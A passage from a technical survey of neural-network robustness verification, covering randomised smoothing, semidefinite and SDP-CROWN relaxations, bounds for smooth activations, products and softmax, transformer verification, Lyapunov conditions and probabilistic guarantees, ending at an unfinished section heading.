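MTL-IBP recovers more than half of the standard accuracy that IBP loses, and its accuracy under PGD attack nearly matches that of adversarial training. It misclassifies about 9% more of the unaltered images than the adversarially trained network does, but its verified accuracy is 20 percentage points higher. Training took 183 minutes, compared with 77 for IBP.

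### What the alternatives guarantee

Adversarial training alone provides no guarantee of robustness. The 63.00% in the table is an upper limit on the adversarially trained network's robust accuracy, and a stronger attack could lower that limit.

Randomised smoothing gives a guarantee without analysing the network's internals. It adds Gaussian noise to many copies of the image, classifies each copy and returns the most common class. If that class is common enough among the noisy copies, no small change to the image can make another class more common.

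*Training-time Canaries* uses a typical procedure for CIFAR-10, with noise of standard deviation σ = 0.25. It uses 100 noisy copies of an image to select a class, then another 10,000 to compute a lower bound p on the probability of that class, with 99.9% confidence. If p is below one half, the classifier abstains. Otherwise, the certified radius is σ·Φ⁻¹(p), where Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into the corresponding number of standard deviations of a normal distribution. A radius of 0.25 requires p to be at least 84.1%. Even if the classifier assigns all 10,000 copies to the selected class, the radius is only about 0.8, because a finite sample can't prove that the probability is 1.

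Randomized smoothing works for networks far too large for convex relaxations, since it only needs to run them. But the certificate has a small chance of being wrong, and it applies to the majority vote over noisy copies of the input, not to the original network. Each certified prediction takes thousands of runs. The certified radius is measured in the ℓ2 norm, or straight-line distance, so the certified region is a ball instead of the box that an LP can represent exactly.

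## Round perturbation sets and semidefinite relaxations

In an ℓ2 ball, unlike in a box, an attacker who changes more coordinates has to change each of them less. With an ℓ2 radius of 32/255, an attacker can change one of a CIFAR-10 image's 3,072 coordinates by 32 levels out of 255, or all of them by about 0.58 levels each.

ℓ2 balls also matter beyond pixel changes. Chiu, Chen and colleagues (2025) note in *SDP-CROWN* that researchers commonly model semantic perturbations, which alter what an image shows, as ℓ2 changes passed through the layers of a generative network.

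### Linear functions over a ball

No finite list of linear inequalities describes a ball, because a polytope has only finitely many flat faces. The disc x1² + x2² ≤ 1, for example, needs the inequality x1·cos t + x2·sin t ≤ 1 for every angle t. A regular 16-sided polygon fitted around the disc has corners only 2% farther from the centre than the disc's edge. In higher dimensions, a polytope needs far more faces to fit a ball this closely.

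Linear bound propagation doesn't need such a list, because the verifier only has to find the lowest value of its final linear function over the permitted set. If the function has coefficients a and the permitted set is the ℓp ball of radius ε around x, the lowest value is

a·x − ε‖a‖_q, where 1/p + 1/q = 1.

The norm ‖·‖_q is called the dual norm of ℓp. The dual of ℓ∞ is ℓ1, so Wong and Kolter's bound contains the sum of absolute values ‖â⁽⁰⁾‖₁. The ℓ2 norm is its own dual, so for an ℓ2 ball we replace that sum with the square root of the sum of squares, ‖â⁽⁰⁾‖₂. The rest of the formula stays the same.

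The same idea works for some nonconvex sets. In an ℓ0 attack, the attacker can change up to k pixels by any amount. To minimise a linear function over these inputs, one can calculate how much each pixel alone could lower it and add up the k largest reductions. *Tight Robustness Certification Through the Convex Hull of ℓ0 Attacks* (2025) uses an exact minimum of this kind in bound propagation. This made the leading complete verifier for such attacks 1.24 to 7.07 times faster on its hardest benchmarks.

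### What the hidden layers lose

Suppose that the inputs of the small network fill the disc x1² + x2² ≤ 1. The true maximum of y is still 2, at (1, 0). By the dual-norm formula, z1 and z2 each lie between −√2 and √2, so the triangle's upper inequality is h ≤ z/2 + √2/2. Adding the two inequalities gives

y ≤ x1 + √2 ≤ 1 + √2, or about 2.41.

This is just enough to prove that y never exceeds 2.5 on the disc. If we enclosed the disc in the square first, we would get the bound of 3 again.

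The remaining error comes from the hidden layer. The pairs (z1, z2) fill a disc of radius √2, but the triangles have to hold on the whole box around it, whose corners are at a distance of 2 from the centre. In n dimensions, the corners of the box are √n times as far from the centre as the edge of the ball, a factor of 28 for an MNIST image and about 55 for a CIFAR-10 image.

The effect on the bound can be nearly as large. Suppose a layer applies a ReLU to each of 784 inputs, and the inputs fill a ball of radius 1 around zero. The sum of the outputs is at most √784 = 28, but the triangle inequalities h ≤ (x + 1)/2 give a bound of (28 + 784)/2 = 406.

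### Treating products as variables

A semidefinite program (SDP) can use information about squares and products that an LP cannot. Raghunathan, Steinhardt and Liang (2018), in *Semidefinite relaxations for certifying robustness to adversarial examples*, construct one as follows:

1. Write each ReLU exactly, as h ≥ 0, h ≥ z and h(h − z) = 0. The equation requires h to be either 0 or z, and the inequalities select the larger.
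2. List the variables in a vector, which for the small network is v = (1, x1, x2, h1, h2). Introduce a matrix P with one entry for every product of two elements of v. The equation h1(h1 − x1 − x2) = 0 is now linear, because it says that the entry for h1² equals the sum of the entries for x1·h1 and x2·h1.
3. Require P to be a matrix that real products could form. Such a matrix has rank one, meaning that all its rows are multiples of v, and it is positive semidefinite, meaning that it has no negative eigenvalues.
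4. Drop the rank condition, which is the only non-convex one.

P is positive semidefinite when the square of every weighted sum of the variables, computed from the entries of P, is at least zero. Each choice of weights gives one linear inequality, so there are infinitely many, and an LP cannot include them all.

Raghunathan and colleagues illustrate the method with the same two-neuron network that we have been using. In the following steps, each square or product stands for its entry in P:

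1. Since h² = hz, we have (2h − z)² = 4h² − 4hz + z² = z² for each neuron.
2. Adding the two neurons gives (2h1 − z1)² + (2h2 − z2)² = z1² + z2² = 2·x1² + 2·x2².
3. This is at most 2 on the disc and at most 4 on the square.
4. If the squares of two numbers add up to S, the numbers add up to at most √(2S). So (2h1 − z1) + (2h2 − z2) is at most 2 on the disc and 2√2 on the square.
5. The left-hand side equals 2y − 2·x1. Therefore y ≤ x1 + 1 on the disc and y ≤ x1 + √2 on the square.

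| Inputs | True maximum of y | Interval bound | Triangle bound | SDP bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Square | 2 | 4 | 3 | 2.41 |
| Disc | 2 | 2.83 | 2.41 | 2 |

The SDP is exact on the disc. On the square, it proves the original property, y ≤ 2.5, without splitting. Unlike the triangle relaxations, the second step limits h1 and h2 together, through their shared inputs.

For a single ReLU, however, the triangle is usually tighter. With bounds [−1, 3] and z = 0, it allows h to reach 0.75, while the SDP allows 0.87. The SDP's advantage comes from combining many neurons and grows with the size of the layer. Raghunathan and colleagues consider a layer of m neurons with d inputs, with each weight chosen at random to be 1 or −1. For the sum of the outputs over the box with ε = 1, the LP's bound is at least md/2, while with high probability the SDP's is at most a constant times (m√d + d√m). If m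 and d are equal, the SDP's bound is smaller by a factor that grows like √d.

They also tested the SDP on three MNIST networks, using boxes with ε = 0.1 and 1,000 test images. The table shows the share of images that each method left uncertified, along with the share that PGD managed to attack:

| Training | PGD attack | SDP | LP |
|---|---|---|---|
| On a bound on the network's gradient | 15% | 20% | 97% |
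| On the LP's dual | 18% | 20% | 22% |
| On PGD attacks | 9% | 18% | 100% |

The SDP gave useful guarantees for all three networks, even though none had been trained for it. The comparison in the last row is a little unfair to LPs, because both methods took l and u for the hidden neurons from interval arithmetic. Tighter intervals would have improved the LP's result and might also have improved the SDP's.

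### Why SDPs stall

Raghunathan and colleagues needed about 25 minutes per image for the SDP, compared with 5 for the LP, and their largest network had only 500 hidden neurons. The SDP's matrix has a row and a column for every input and every neuron, so it has about 1.65 million entries for that network and would have more than 4 billion for a network with 65,000 neurons. The semidefinite condition applies to the whole matrix, and solving times grow roughly with the cube of the number of neurons. Chiu and colleagues consider SDPs impractical above about 10,000 neurons, even with the best solvers and hardware.

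A second problem is that the SDP can stop being exact in deeper networks. *On the Tightness of Semidefinite Relaxations for Certifying Robustness to Adversarial Examples* (Zhang, 2020) studied the related task of finding the nearest input that brings a layer's outputs within a given distance of a target. On a small convolutional MNIST network, the SDP was exact 100% of the time for one layer and 0% for two or more. Each instance took between 15 and 60 minutes.

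Applying a ReLU twice shows how the error grows. The second ReLU has no effect, since its input is never negative. Suppose z lies in [−1, 1], and take z = 0, where the true output is 0. Without the rank condition, the entry for z² can be as large as 1 even though z is 0. For the first output h, (2h − z)² = z² ≤ 1 then gives only h ≤ 0.5. For the second output h′, the same argument gives (2h′ − h)² = h² ≤ h ≤ 0.5, so h′ can reach about 0.60. A verifier would recognise the second ReLU as stable and encode it exactly, but it cannot do that for unstable neurons in deeper layers.

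With one hidden layer, the shape of the input set also affects whether an SDP can be proved exact. *Tight Semidefinite Relaxations for Verifying Robustness of Neural Networks* (Azuma, Kim and Yamashita, 2025) gives conditions under which another SDP, DeepSDP, is exact for one hidden layer and an ellipsoid of inputs. For a box, the result requires a diagonal weight matrix, so each neuron depends on only one input.

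One compromise is to impose the semidefinite condition on only small parts of the matrix. Maleki, Sadig and colleagues (2026), in *Certified Robustness via Sparse Second-Order Cone Relaxations*, select pairs of variables whose products seem likely to matter. For each pair, they require the square of the matrix entry representing the product to be at most the product of the entries representing the two variables' squares. This gives a second-order cone program, which is easier to solve than an SDP and at least as tight as the LP it extends. On a fully connected MNIST network, it was orders of magnitude faster than the SDP. They also tried faster relaxations first and used tighter ones only for rival classes they had not yet ruled out, which matched the SDP's certified accuracy in up to 86.3% less time. Their experiments cover only box-shaped perturbation sets.

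### SDP-CROWN

SDP-CROWN keeps the backward pass and changes only the constant that each layer adds to the bound. Chiu and colleagues derived the new constant analytically from an SDP, so the verifier doesn't have to solve one.

Suppose that a layer's pre-activations z lie in a ball of radius r around zero, and that the backward pass has coefficients c on the layer's outputs. It needs a linear function of z that is never larger than c·ReLU(z). For any slopes g, let

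φ_i = max(g_i − c_i, −g_i, 0).

Checking positive and negative z_i separately shows that c_i·ReLU(z_i) − g_i·z_i is at least −φ_i·|z_i|. The sum of the terms φ_i·|z_i| is at most r‖φ‖₂ on the ball, so

c·ReLU(z) ≥ g·z − r‖φ‖₂.

With the same slopes, α-CROWN subtracts r‖φ‖₁ because its bound must hold over the whole box. The ℓ1 norm can be up to √n times the ℓ2 norm, so the new constant can be up to √n times smaller. Chiu and colleagues prove that no better constant exists for these slopes when the ball is centred at zero.

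For a ball with centre ẑ, the constant to subtract is

½·(λ(r² − ‖ẑ‖₂²) + ‖φ‖₂²/λ), with φ_i = max(g_i + λẑ_i − c_i, −g_i − λẑ_i, 0).

Any positive λ gives a valid bound, and the verifier optimises λ together with the slopes. This adds one parameter per layer, whereas a full SDP needs about n² for a layer of n neurons.

In the disc version of the small network, r is √2, both elements of c are −1, and α-CROWN uses the slopes −1/2. Both elements of φ are then 1/2, so r‖φ‖₂ = 1 and the bound is y ≤ x1 + 1 ≤ 2, which is exact. Using r‖φ‖₁ = √2 instead gives the triangle's bound of 2.41.

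### Why SDP-CROWN needed regularised networks

The verifier needs a ball that contains each layer's pre-activations. SDP-CROWN computes the ball's radius by multiplying the previous layer's radius by the spectral norm of the weight matrix, the largest factor by which the matrix can stretch any vector. A ReLU never increases the distance between two points, so it needs no factor. The product of the spectral norms is an upper bound on the network's Lipschitz constant, the greatest change in the output per unit of change in the input.

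Chiu and colleagues retrained all their test networks to keep this product small. They then compared SDP-CROWN with α-CROWN, with β-CROWN's branch and bound, and with a simple test that multiplies ε by a Lipschitz bound to see how far the margin could fall. The table gives verified accuracy on 200 images, with the mean time per image in brackets. The PGD column gives an upper limit on what any verifier could prove.

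| Network | ε | PGD limit | α-CROWN | β-CROWN | Lipschitz test | SDP-CROWN |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, fully connected | 1.0 | 54% | 1.5% (1.2 s) | 36% (302 s) | 29% | 32.5% (2.5 s) |
| MNIST, small convolutional | 0.3 | 84.5% | 0% (17 s) | 16% (257 s) | 77.5% | 81.5% (12 s) |
| CIFAR-10, small convolutional | 24/255 | 52.5% | 6% (4.4 s) | 17.5% (146 s) | 33% | 43.5% (9 s) |
| CIFAR-10, large convolutional | 8/255 | 72.5% | 2.5% (47 s) | 5% (289 s) | 47.5% | 63.5% (73 s) |

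The large network has about 65,000 neurons. On three of the four networks, even the simple Lipschitz test beat branch and bound by a wide margin, which shows how poorly interval-based methods approximate a ball. On the small fully connected network, branch and bound did slightly better than SDP-CROWN. A full SDP reached 53% on that network, almost the PGD limit, but took about 18 minutes per image and was too slow for the other networks.

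Keeping the Lipschitz constant small makes a network less accurate. The small convolutional MNIST network in the table classifies 87.5% of unaltered images correctly, and the product of its spectral norms is 1.14. The same architecture with ordinary training reaches 98.5%, but the product is 1,132. For that network, the bound therefore lets an input ball of radius 0.15 grow to a radius of 170 at the output, which makes it far too loose to prove anything.

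Much of this growth is an artifact of using balls. A layer stretches some directions much more than others, so it turns a ball into a long, thin ellipsoid, usually tilted relative to the coordinate axes. An extension of SDP-CROWN uses ellipsoids instead of balls, but they must be aligned with the coordinate axes. Suppose z1 and z2 both equaled x1 + x2. The disc would then map to a line segment in the (z1, z2) plane, and h1 − h2 would always be zero. The extension would enclose this segment in a disc of radius 2, which contains (1, −1), where h1 − h2 = 1.

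### Keeping the tilted shape

In November 2026, Chiu and colleagues published affine-image SDP-CROWN, which represents a layer's pre-activations as the exact image of an ellipsoid under the layer's weights. This keeps the condition z1 = z2 in the example above. The description is exact for the first layer, and in later layers any error in the shape comes from earlier layers.

The new description requires a large matrix, built from the layer's weights, to be positive semidefinite. Enforcing this directly would mean solving the slow SDP again. The original SDP-CROWN replaced it with a stronger condition based on the spectral norm, which works well only when that norm is small. Its successor uses diagonal dominance, which requires each diagonal entry to be at least as large as the sum of the absolute values of the other entries in its row. Any symmetric matrix that meets this condition is positive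 semidefinite. Checking it takes only additions, and the verifier can rescale the coordinates to make the condition easier to meet.

Diagonal dominance suits convolutional layers because two inputs interact only if they appear in the same small window, which leaves most of the matrix's entries at zero. The condition is stricter than necessary, which can loosen the bound but never makes it invalid. The new method also optimises the slopes g freely, whereas the original took them from α-CROWN.

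Chiu and colleagues tested the method on five convolutional networks without Lipschitz regularisation. They applied the new description to the first layer only. The branch-and-bound methods had a limit of 150 seconds per image.

| Network | ε | PGD limit | β-CROWN | Original SDP-CROWN | Affine-image | Affine-image with branch and bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, ordinary training | 0.15 | 98% | 29.5% (109 s) | 42% (8 s) | 69% (10 s) | 86.5% (27 s) |
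| MNIST, adversarial training | 0.25 | 98.5% | 2.5% (147 s) | 33% (8 s) | 90.5% (4 s) | 96.5% (7 s) |
| CIFAR-10, ordinary training | 8/255 | 75.5% | 24% (105 s) | 34.5% (7 s) | 51.5% (21 s) | 61.5% (40 s) |
| CIFAR-10, CNN-A-Adv | 32/255 | 63.5% | 12.5% (122 s) | 9% (8 s) | 39.5% (25 s) | 49% (49 s) |
| CIFAR-10, CNN-A-Adv4 | 32/255 | 53% | 12.5% (118 s) | 14.5% (7 s) | 37.5% (21 s) | 42% (43 s) |

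The paper's abstract gives the improvement over earlier methods as "17% to 57.5%". These are percentage points, measured against the best earlier method on each network. The smallest gain is from 34.5% to 51.5% and the largest from 33% to 90.5%, which are relative gains of about 49% and 174%. With branch and bound, the gains range from 27 to 63.5 points. On the Lipschitz-regularised networks, where the original method already worked well, the new one adds 2 to 11.5 points without branching.

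The adversarially trained MNIST network now has a verified accuracy of 96.5% at a radius of 0.25. The regularised network with the same architecture cannot match that at any radius, because it misclassifies 12.5% of the unaltered images. On CIFAR-10, the best verified accuracy is still 11 to 14.5 points below the PGD limit, and the radii are small. The method also works only for ReLU networks, because its derivation depends on the two linear pieces of the ReLU.

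## Smooth activations, products of variables and non-linear properties

Like affine-image SDP-CROWN, exact verifiers depend on the ReLU's two linear pieces, but many widely used networks contain functions with no linear pieces. The language model GPT-2, for example, uses a smooth activation called GELU, and its attention layers multiply variables. A verifier can still bound such functions with linear inequalities, but splitting the problem into finitely many cases cannot make those inequalities exact.

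### Tangents and chords

The graph of a smooth activation is a curve, and even the smallest convex set containing it has a curved edge, which would take infinitely many linear inequalities to describe. A backward pass needs only one line above the curve and one below. Where the curve bends upwards, as exp(z) does everywhere, the chord between its endpoints lies above it and every tangent lies below. These positions are reversed where the curve bends downwards.

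The S-shaped functions tanh and sigmoid bend upwards for negative inputs and downwards for positive ones. On an interval that crosses zero, the upper line may have to be a chord that is also tangent to the curve at one end. For tanh on [−2, 2], the line 0.58z + 0.20 (rounded) starts at the curve's left end, (−2, −0.96), and touches the curve again at z = 0.77. At z = −0.77 it allows a value of −0.25, although tanh is −0.65 there. This error of 0.40 would remain even if an LP used every tangent, because this part of the line lies on the boundary of the smallest convex set containing the curve.

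### Shifting a line until it fits

Developers have usually derived such lines by hand for each activation. Kern, Antal and colleagues (2026), in *Shifting-based Optimizable Linear Relaxations for General Activation Functions*, give a rule that works for almost any function f. For any slope m, the line mz + b lies on or above f if

b = max (f(z) − mz), over all z between l and u.

Using the minimum instead gives a line on or below f. Every slope therefore gives a valid bound, and the verifier can optimise the slopes by gradient steps, as α-CROWN does for ReLUs. For tanh on [−2, 2], the upper lines include:

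| Slope m | Offset b | Where the line touches the curve |
|---|---|---|
| 0.07 | 0.82 | z = 2 |
| 0.50 | 0.27 | z = 0.88 |
| 0.58 | 0.20 | z = 0.77 |
| 1.00 | 1.04 | z = −2 |

As with ReLUs, the best slope depends on what the verifier is bounding. The slope 0.07 gives the exact maximum of tanh(z), which is 0.96, while the slope 0.5 gives the exact maximum of tanh(z) − z/2, which is 0.27. A slope of 1 is never useful, because its line lies above the line with slope 0.58 everywhere except at z = −2, where they meet. Kern and colleagues restrict the slopes to the useful range, here about 0.07 to 0.58. Without this restriction, their optimisation was unstable.

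For tanh, b is easy to find because the maximum is either at an endpoint or where the curve has slope m, and a formula gives those points. GELU and Mish, another smooth activation, have no such formula, so the program encloses each function between two piecewise linear functions before the optimisation starts. It samples the function at several points and uses a limit on its steepness to bound how far it can rise or fall between them. Finding b then only requires checking the ends of the linear pieces.

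Kern and colleagues tested the method on convolutional MNIST networks with ε = 8/255, using 100 images for each activation:

| Activation | Images with no attack found | Proved by α-CROWN | Proved by shifting |
|---|---|---|---|
| GELU | 92 | 70 | 75 |
| Swish, z·sigmoid(z) | 86 | 47 | 76 |
| Mish | 92 | 6 | 66 |
| LiSHT, z·tanh(z) | 95 | 9 | 86 |

The gain is small for GELU, for which α-CROWN has its own hand-designed linear bounds, and for ordinary tanh and sigmoid networks, where shifting took longer and proved 21 and 33 properties respectively, against 20 and 33. The gain is large for activations that α-CROWN has to break into simpler functions. For example, a verifier that bounds z and tanh(z) separately ignores that they always have the same sign, so it can't prove that their product is never negative. On CIFAR-10 networks, the new method verified at most 28 of 100 images for any activation,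 and none for LiSHT.

### Products of two variables

The product w = xy bends upwards along the line y = x and downwards along the line y = −x, so a plane that touches its graph in the middle crosses it. The standard substitute is a set of four inequalities named after Garth McCormick. If x lies in [l_x, u_x] and y in [l_y, u_y], then x − l_x and y − l_y are never negative, and neither is their product. Expanding (x − l_x)(y − l_y) ≥ 0 gives

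w ≥ l_y·x + l_x·y − l_x·l_y,

and the other three pairs of bounds work the same way. When both variables lie in [−1, 1], the inequalities are:

- w ≥ x + y − 1
- w ≥ −x − y − 1
- w ≤ x − y + 1
- w ≤ −x + y + 1

At x = y = 0, the four inequalities allow any w from −1 to 1, although the true product is 0. Adding more linear inequalities in x, y and w would not reduce this error, because the four already describe the smallest convex set containing the graph. Splitting the range of x at 0 reduces the worst error to 0.5, which for x in [0, 1] occurs at x = 0.5 and y = 0. The worst error is always a quarter of the product of the two widths, so halving both ranges divides it by four.

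The inequalities also don't account for any connection between x and y. If y always equals x, the product is a square and can't be negative, but the inequalities still allow it to be −1 at the origin.

A backward pass can also use only one lower plane at a time. The plane w ≥ x + y − 1 alone gives a minimum of −3 on the square, but the true minimum is −1. An LP with both lower planes gives −1. The backward pass can match this by using the average of the two planes, w ≥ −1, but it has to find the right weights for averaging them.

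*GEAR* (Zhou, Chen and colleagues, 2026) uses backward passes to solve general optimisation problems that contain products, quotients and trigonometric functions. The solver picks a McCormick plane according to its value on the current box. This gives a looser bound per box than an LP with all the planes, but a GPU can bound many boxes at once. With 180 seconds per problem, GEAR solved 421 of 505 problems, including 38 that Gurobi did not, while Gurobi solved 401, including 18 that GEAR did not. GEAR works best on strongly non-linear problems with a low or moderate number of variables, and less well on large structured ones.

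### Splitting functions that never become linear

Unlike a ReLU, a smooth function stays curved however often a verifier splits its input interval, but the error of a linear bound shrinks quickly. For the linear upper bound on tanh, the worst error is 0.40 on [−2, 2], 0.28 on [−2, 0] and 0.08 on [−1, 0]. On short intervals, each halving divides the error by about four.

If the true margin is strictly positive throughout the input box, small enough pieces will therefore prove it. But the number of pieces has no limit like 2^n, and the search may never end if the smallest margin is exactly zero.

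The verifier also has to decide where to split, and the midpoint can be a poor choice. On [−1, 9], for example, tanh is almost flat above 3, so splitting at 4 leaves nearly all of the bend in one piece. GenBaB, which Shi, Jin and colleagues (2024) describe in *Neural Network Verification with Branch-and-Bound for General Nonlinearities*, computes good splitting points in advance and stores them in a table for use during the search. To choose which neuron to split, it estimates how much each split would help, using linear bounds it already has. GenBaB is now part of α,β-CROWN and handles any function for which the verifier has linear bounds, including products.

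### Softmax and attention

A transformer represents a sentence, or an image cut into patches, as a list of tokens. Each token is a vector of numbers. An attention head updates every token using the others:

1. Linear maps compute a query q, a key k and a value v for each token. The score of token j for token i is s_ij = q_i·k_j/√d, where d is the length of the query and key vectors.
2. The softmax function turns the scores for token i into positive weights that add up to 1: a_ij = exp(s_ij) / Σ_r exp(s_ir).
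3. The new vector for token i is the weighted sum Σ_j a_ij·v_j.

The queries, keys, values and attention weights all depend on the input, so both the scores and the weighted sums contain products of variables. With 16 tokens and vectors of length 64, one attention head has 16 · 16 · 64 = 16,384 products in its scores and another 16,384 in its output. Each product needs McCormick inequalities and adds some error.

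Softmax divides an exponential by a sum of exponentials. Suppose there are two tokens whose scores, s₁ and s₂, both lie in [−1, 1]. The exponentials lie between 0.37 and 2.72, and their sum between 0.74 and 5.44. Dividing these intervals gives a weight between 0.07 and 3.69, even though a weight cannot exceed 1. The bounds are too loose because the same exponential appears in both the numerator and the denominator. Rewriting the first token's weight as 1/(1 + exp(s₂ − s₁)) removes the repetition and gives the true range, 0.12 to 0.88.

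With more tokens, rewriting each weight is not enough, because the weights also constrain one another. *Vertex-Softmax* (2026) instead minimises the whole weighted sum Σ c_j·a_j exactly, for fixed numbers c_j and scores that vary independently within intervals. Raising a token's score pulls the sum towards that token's c_j. At the minimum, tokens whose c_j is below the sum therefore have their highest scores, and tokens whose c_j is above it have their lowest. After sorting the tokens by c_j, the verifier only has to try each possible dividing point between the two groups.

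For three tokens with c = (0, 1, 2) and scores in [−1, 1], the softmax-weighted sum of c is 0.32 when the first score is 1 and the others are −1. It is 0.60 when the first two scores are 1 and the third is −1, so the minimum is 0.32. Bounding the three weights separately gives a lower bound of only 0.19.

This problem can be rewritten as an LP. If the exponentials are the variables, the weighted sum is a ratio of two linear functions over a box, and a standard substitution makes the objective linear. However, the method is exact only for the softmax itself, because in a real attention head the values v_j also vary and the scores depend on shared inputs.

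### Which transformers verifiers can handle

*Fast and Precise Certification of Transformers* (Bonaert, Dimitrov and colleagues, 2021) presents an early method based on zonotopes. A zonotope is the set of points reached from a centre by adding fixed vectors, each multiplied by a number between −1 and 1. When two neurons depend on the same number, the zonotope captures how their values vary together, which intervals cannot do.

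The transformers in the 2026 verification competition are still small. Ladner and colleagues describe two image classifiers with 68,000 to 76,000 parameters, two or three layers and three attention heads. The classifiers get about 60% of CIFAR-10 images right. The benchmark's designers replaced layer normalisation, which divides by a quantity computed from the input, with batch normalisation, which is linear after training. They also removed images that PGD could attack and images that a simple backward pass could certify at ε = 1/255. They then chose 100 of the remaining images at random for each network.

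The number of inputs matters as well as the number of parameters. Another benchmark in the competition contains image generators, including some vision transformers, with 500,000 to 68 million parameters. These networks have only five inputs, so a verifier can split the input box instead of the neurons.

GPT-2, with 124 million parameters, is near the limit of what current methods can handle. *Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) tests whether GPT-2's next-token prediction stays the same under small changes. The method builds a zonotope from the network's derivatives and enlarges it by a safety factor. At ε = 0.002, it certified 54% of 50 samples with a factor of 1.5 and 40% with a factor of 2. The factor of 2 was large enough to eliminate wrong certificates in 450 tests on GPT-2 and a smaller model. The factor comes from experiments, so these certificates are strong evidence but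 not proofs.

*The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability* (Ladner and Althoff, 2026) obtains sound bounds for GPT-2, but only for one layer at a time. Researchers often interpret a language model by training simpler networks to imitate its layers, and the paper bounds how far such an imitation can differ from the original layer. Computing the bound took about 1.4 minutes per layer and sample on a laptop. Retraining one imitation with the bound in the loss lowered the bound by about 90%.

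Combining such results into a proof about the whole model requires every output that one layer can produce to lie inside the input set assumed for the next. Ladner and Althoff instead built each layer's input set from sampled activations, because verifiers do not yet scale to the full model. At layer 6, the set was about five times too small. Using another approach, *Towards Verifiable Transformers* (2026) could exhaustively check small circuits in transformers designed for a logic solver, but checking a model of GPT-2's size directly remained intractable.

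### Properties that are not linear

Robustness is a linear property of the outputs, since the margin is one score minus another. Qin and colleagues (2019), in *Verification of Non-Linear Specifications for Neural Networks*, studied non-linear properties. One requires that when a network predicts the motion of a pendulum, the predicted state has no more energy than the current one. Kinetic energy grows with the square of the speed, so the condition is quadratic. Another, which involves softmax probabilities, limits how different in meaning a wrong class may be from the right one.

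Their solution is to relax the property along with the network. In practice, one can add the property to the network as extra layers and check whether the final output stays below zero. In the competition's power-grid benchmark, for example, the networks predict how to run a grid, and extra layers with squares, sines and cosines calculate how badly the prediction violates the physical constraints. The competition's old file format could not express such functions in a property, but the one introduced in 2026 supports non-linear operations and properties that involve several networks.

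Some properties compare two runs of the same network. Global robustness, for instance, requires similar outputs for every pair of similar inputs, not just for inputs near one chosen image. An LP can include two copies of the network and a constraint that their inputs differ by at most ε. But each copy's input can lie anywhere in the input space, so most neurons are unstable, and relaxing each copy separately is very loose. *Differential Zonotopes for Verifying Global Robustness of DNNs* (2026) adapts zonotopes to this problem.

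### Lyapunov conditions

Engineers who use a network to control a machine often want to prove that the machine settles at a target state x*. One way is to find a Lyapunov function V, which is zero at x* and positive everywhere else, and to show that it falls at every step:

V(g(x)) < V(x) for all x other than x*,

where g(x) is the state that follows x. Li and colleagues combine the controller, the model of the machine and V into one function, which α,β-CROWN can bound like any other network.

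The condition is hardest to prove near the target, where both sides approach zero. Take g(x) = x/2 and V(x) = x², so V falls to a quarter of its value at every step. On an interval from l to u, with l positive, bounding the two sides separately proves the condition only if u²/4 < l², or u < 2l. Ten such intervals can cover the range from 0.001 to 1, but no finite number can cover the range all the way down to 0. Li and colleagues therefore allow a small tolerance in the condition, which weakens the guarantee close to the target.

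The equations that describe the machine's behavior can also be non-linear. One competition benchmark, about a small drone, replaces them with a ReLU network trained to approximate them. This makes the problem easier for verifiers, but the proof then applies only to the network's approximation of the drone.

### Networks in a feedback loop

At each step, the controller's output changes the state, which becomes the controller's next input. Bounding the controller and the machine separately can ignore how the output depends on the state. Suppose the state x starts in [−1, 1], the controller outputs u = −x/2, and the next state is x + u. The state then halves at every step. Interval bounds allow x = 1 together with u = 0.5, so they give [−1.5, 1.5] after one step and about [−58, 58] after ten, when the true range is roughly [−0.001, 0.001].

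In *Closing the Loop*, Akinwande, Kochenderfer and Barrett (2026) unroll the system into one large graph, with a copy of the controller and the dynamics for each step, and pass linear bounds through all of it. In the example, the bounds would then contain x − x/2, which simplifies to x/2. For non-linear dynamics, they compute upper and lower values on a grid of points. They choose a plane's slope and shift the plane until it lies above all the upper values, which is Kern and colleagues' rule in several dimensions. If the bounds are too loose, their algorithm splits either a neuron in the controller or the range of a state variable at any step.

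Earlier solvers that considered the whole loop at once used MILPs, which did not scale to large networks. Unrolling still lengthens the graph with every step, and any relaxation error in an early step affects all later ones.

### Word substitutions

Replacing words with synonyms gives a finite list of sentences rather than a continuous region. If ten words each have five possible versions, there are 5^10, or about 9.8 million, sentences. An LP can avoid listing them by allowing blends of the versions. A language model represents each word as a vector, so the LP gives each version of a word a non-negative weight, requires the weights for that word to add up to 1, and uses the weighted average of the vectors. The ten words need 50 weights, and a proof that holds for all allowed weights covers all 9.8 million sentences.

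Ladner and Althoff construct their sets this way. *Language Models That Walk the Talk* (Chen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) applies formal verification to synonym substitutions to certify fairness and the detection of toxic text. Sets built this way also contain blends that correspond to no word, and a proof can fail because of them. Requiring each weight to be 0 or 1 would exclude the blends but turn the LP into a MILP.

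Neither version covers rewordings outside the list, such as those that change the order or number of words. The property may also be false. Ladner and Althoff found that replacing one word with a synonym changed GPT-2's next-token prediction in 21% of cases.

### Rotations and camera movements

When an image rotates by an angle θ, the point (x, y) moves to (x·cos θ − y·sin θ, x·sin θ + y·cos θ), which changes the brightness of each pixel. The pixels all vary with the single number θ, so the rotated images form a curve in a space with thousands of dimensions. A box around this curve lets each pixel vary independently, and almost none of the images in it are rotations of the original.

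Dividing the angles into short ranges makes the boxes smaller. A competition benchmark for cameras on indoor robots bounds each pixel by its lowest and highest values during a tiny movement, such as a rotation of up to 0.00025 degrees in either direction. Covering one degree would take 2,000 such boxes for a single image.

Another option is to place a network that generates the altered images in front of the classifier. The verifier then searches over the generator's few inputs instead of pixels. One benchmark does this for sheared digits. Its proofs cover only the images the generator can produce, which may differ from real sheared images.

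### Probabilities over inputs

An LP finds the worst feasible point regardless of how likely that point is, so it cannot directly prove that a network is correct on, say, 99% of inputs. A verifier can instead prove correctness on some regions of inputs and add up the probabilities of those regions.

If the small network's inputs are spread evenly over the square, y is at most 1.5 for about 86% of them. The joint constraint from the earlier section, y ≤ x1 + 1, proves that y ≤ 1.5 wherever x1 is at most 0.5, which is 75% of the square. The triangle bound, y ≤ x1 + 2, proves it for only 25%. Splitting the square into smaller regions would bring both figures closer to 86%, but in hundreds of dimensions there would be too many regions.

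Sampling avoids this problem but cannot give certainty. If none of 1,000 random inputs is a violation, one can conclude with 95% confidence that violations make up less than about 0.3% of the distribution. Two tools in the 2026 competition, NNV and n2v, include a related statistical method called conformal inference, which scales to larger networks but gives only probabilistic guarantees.

### For every x there is a y

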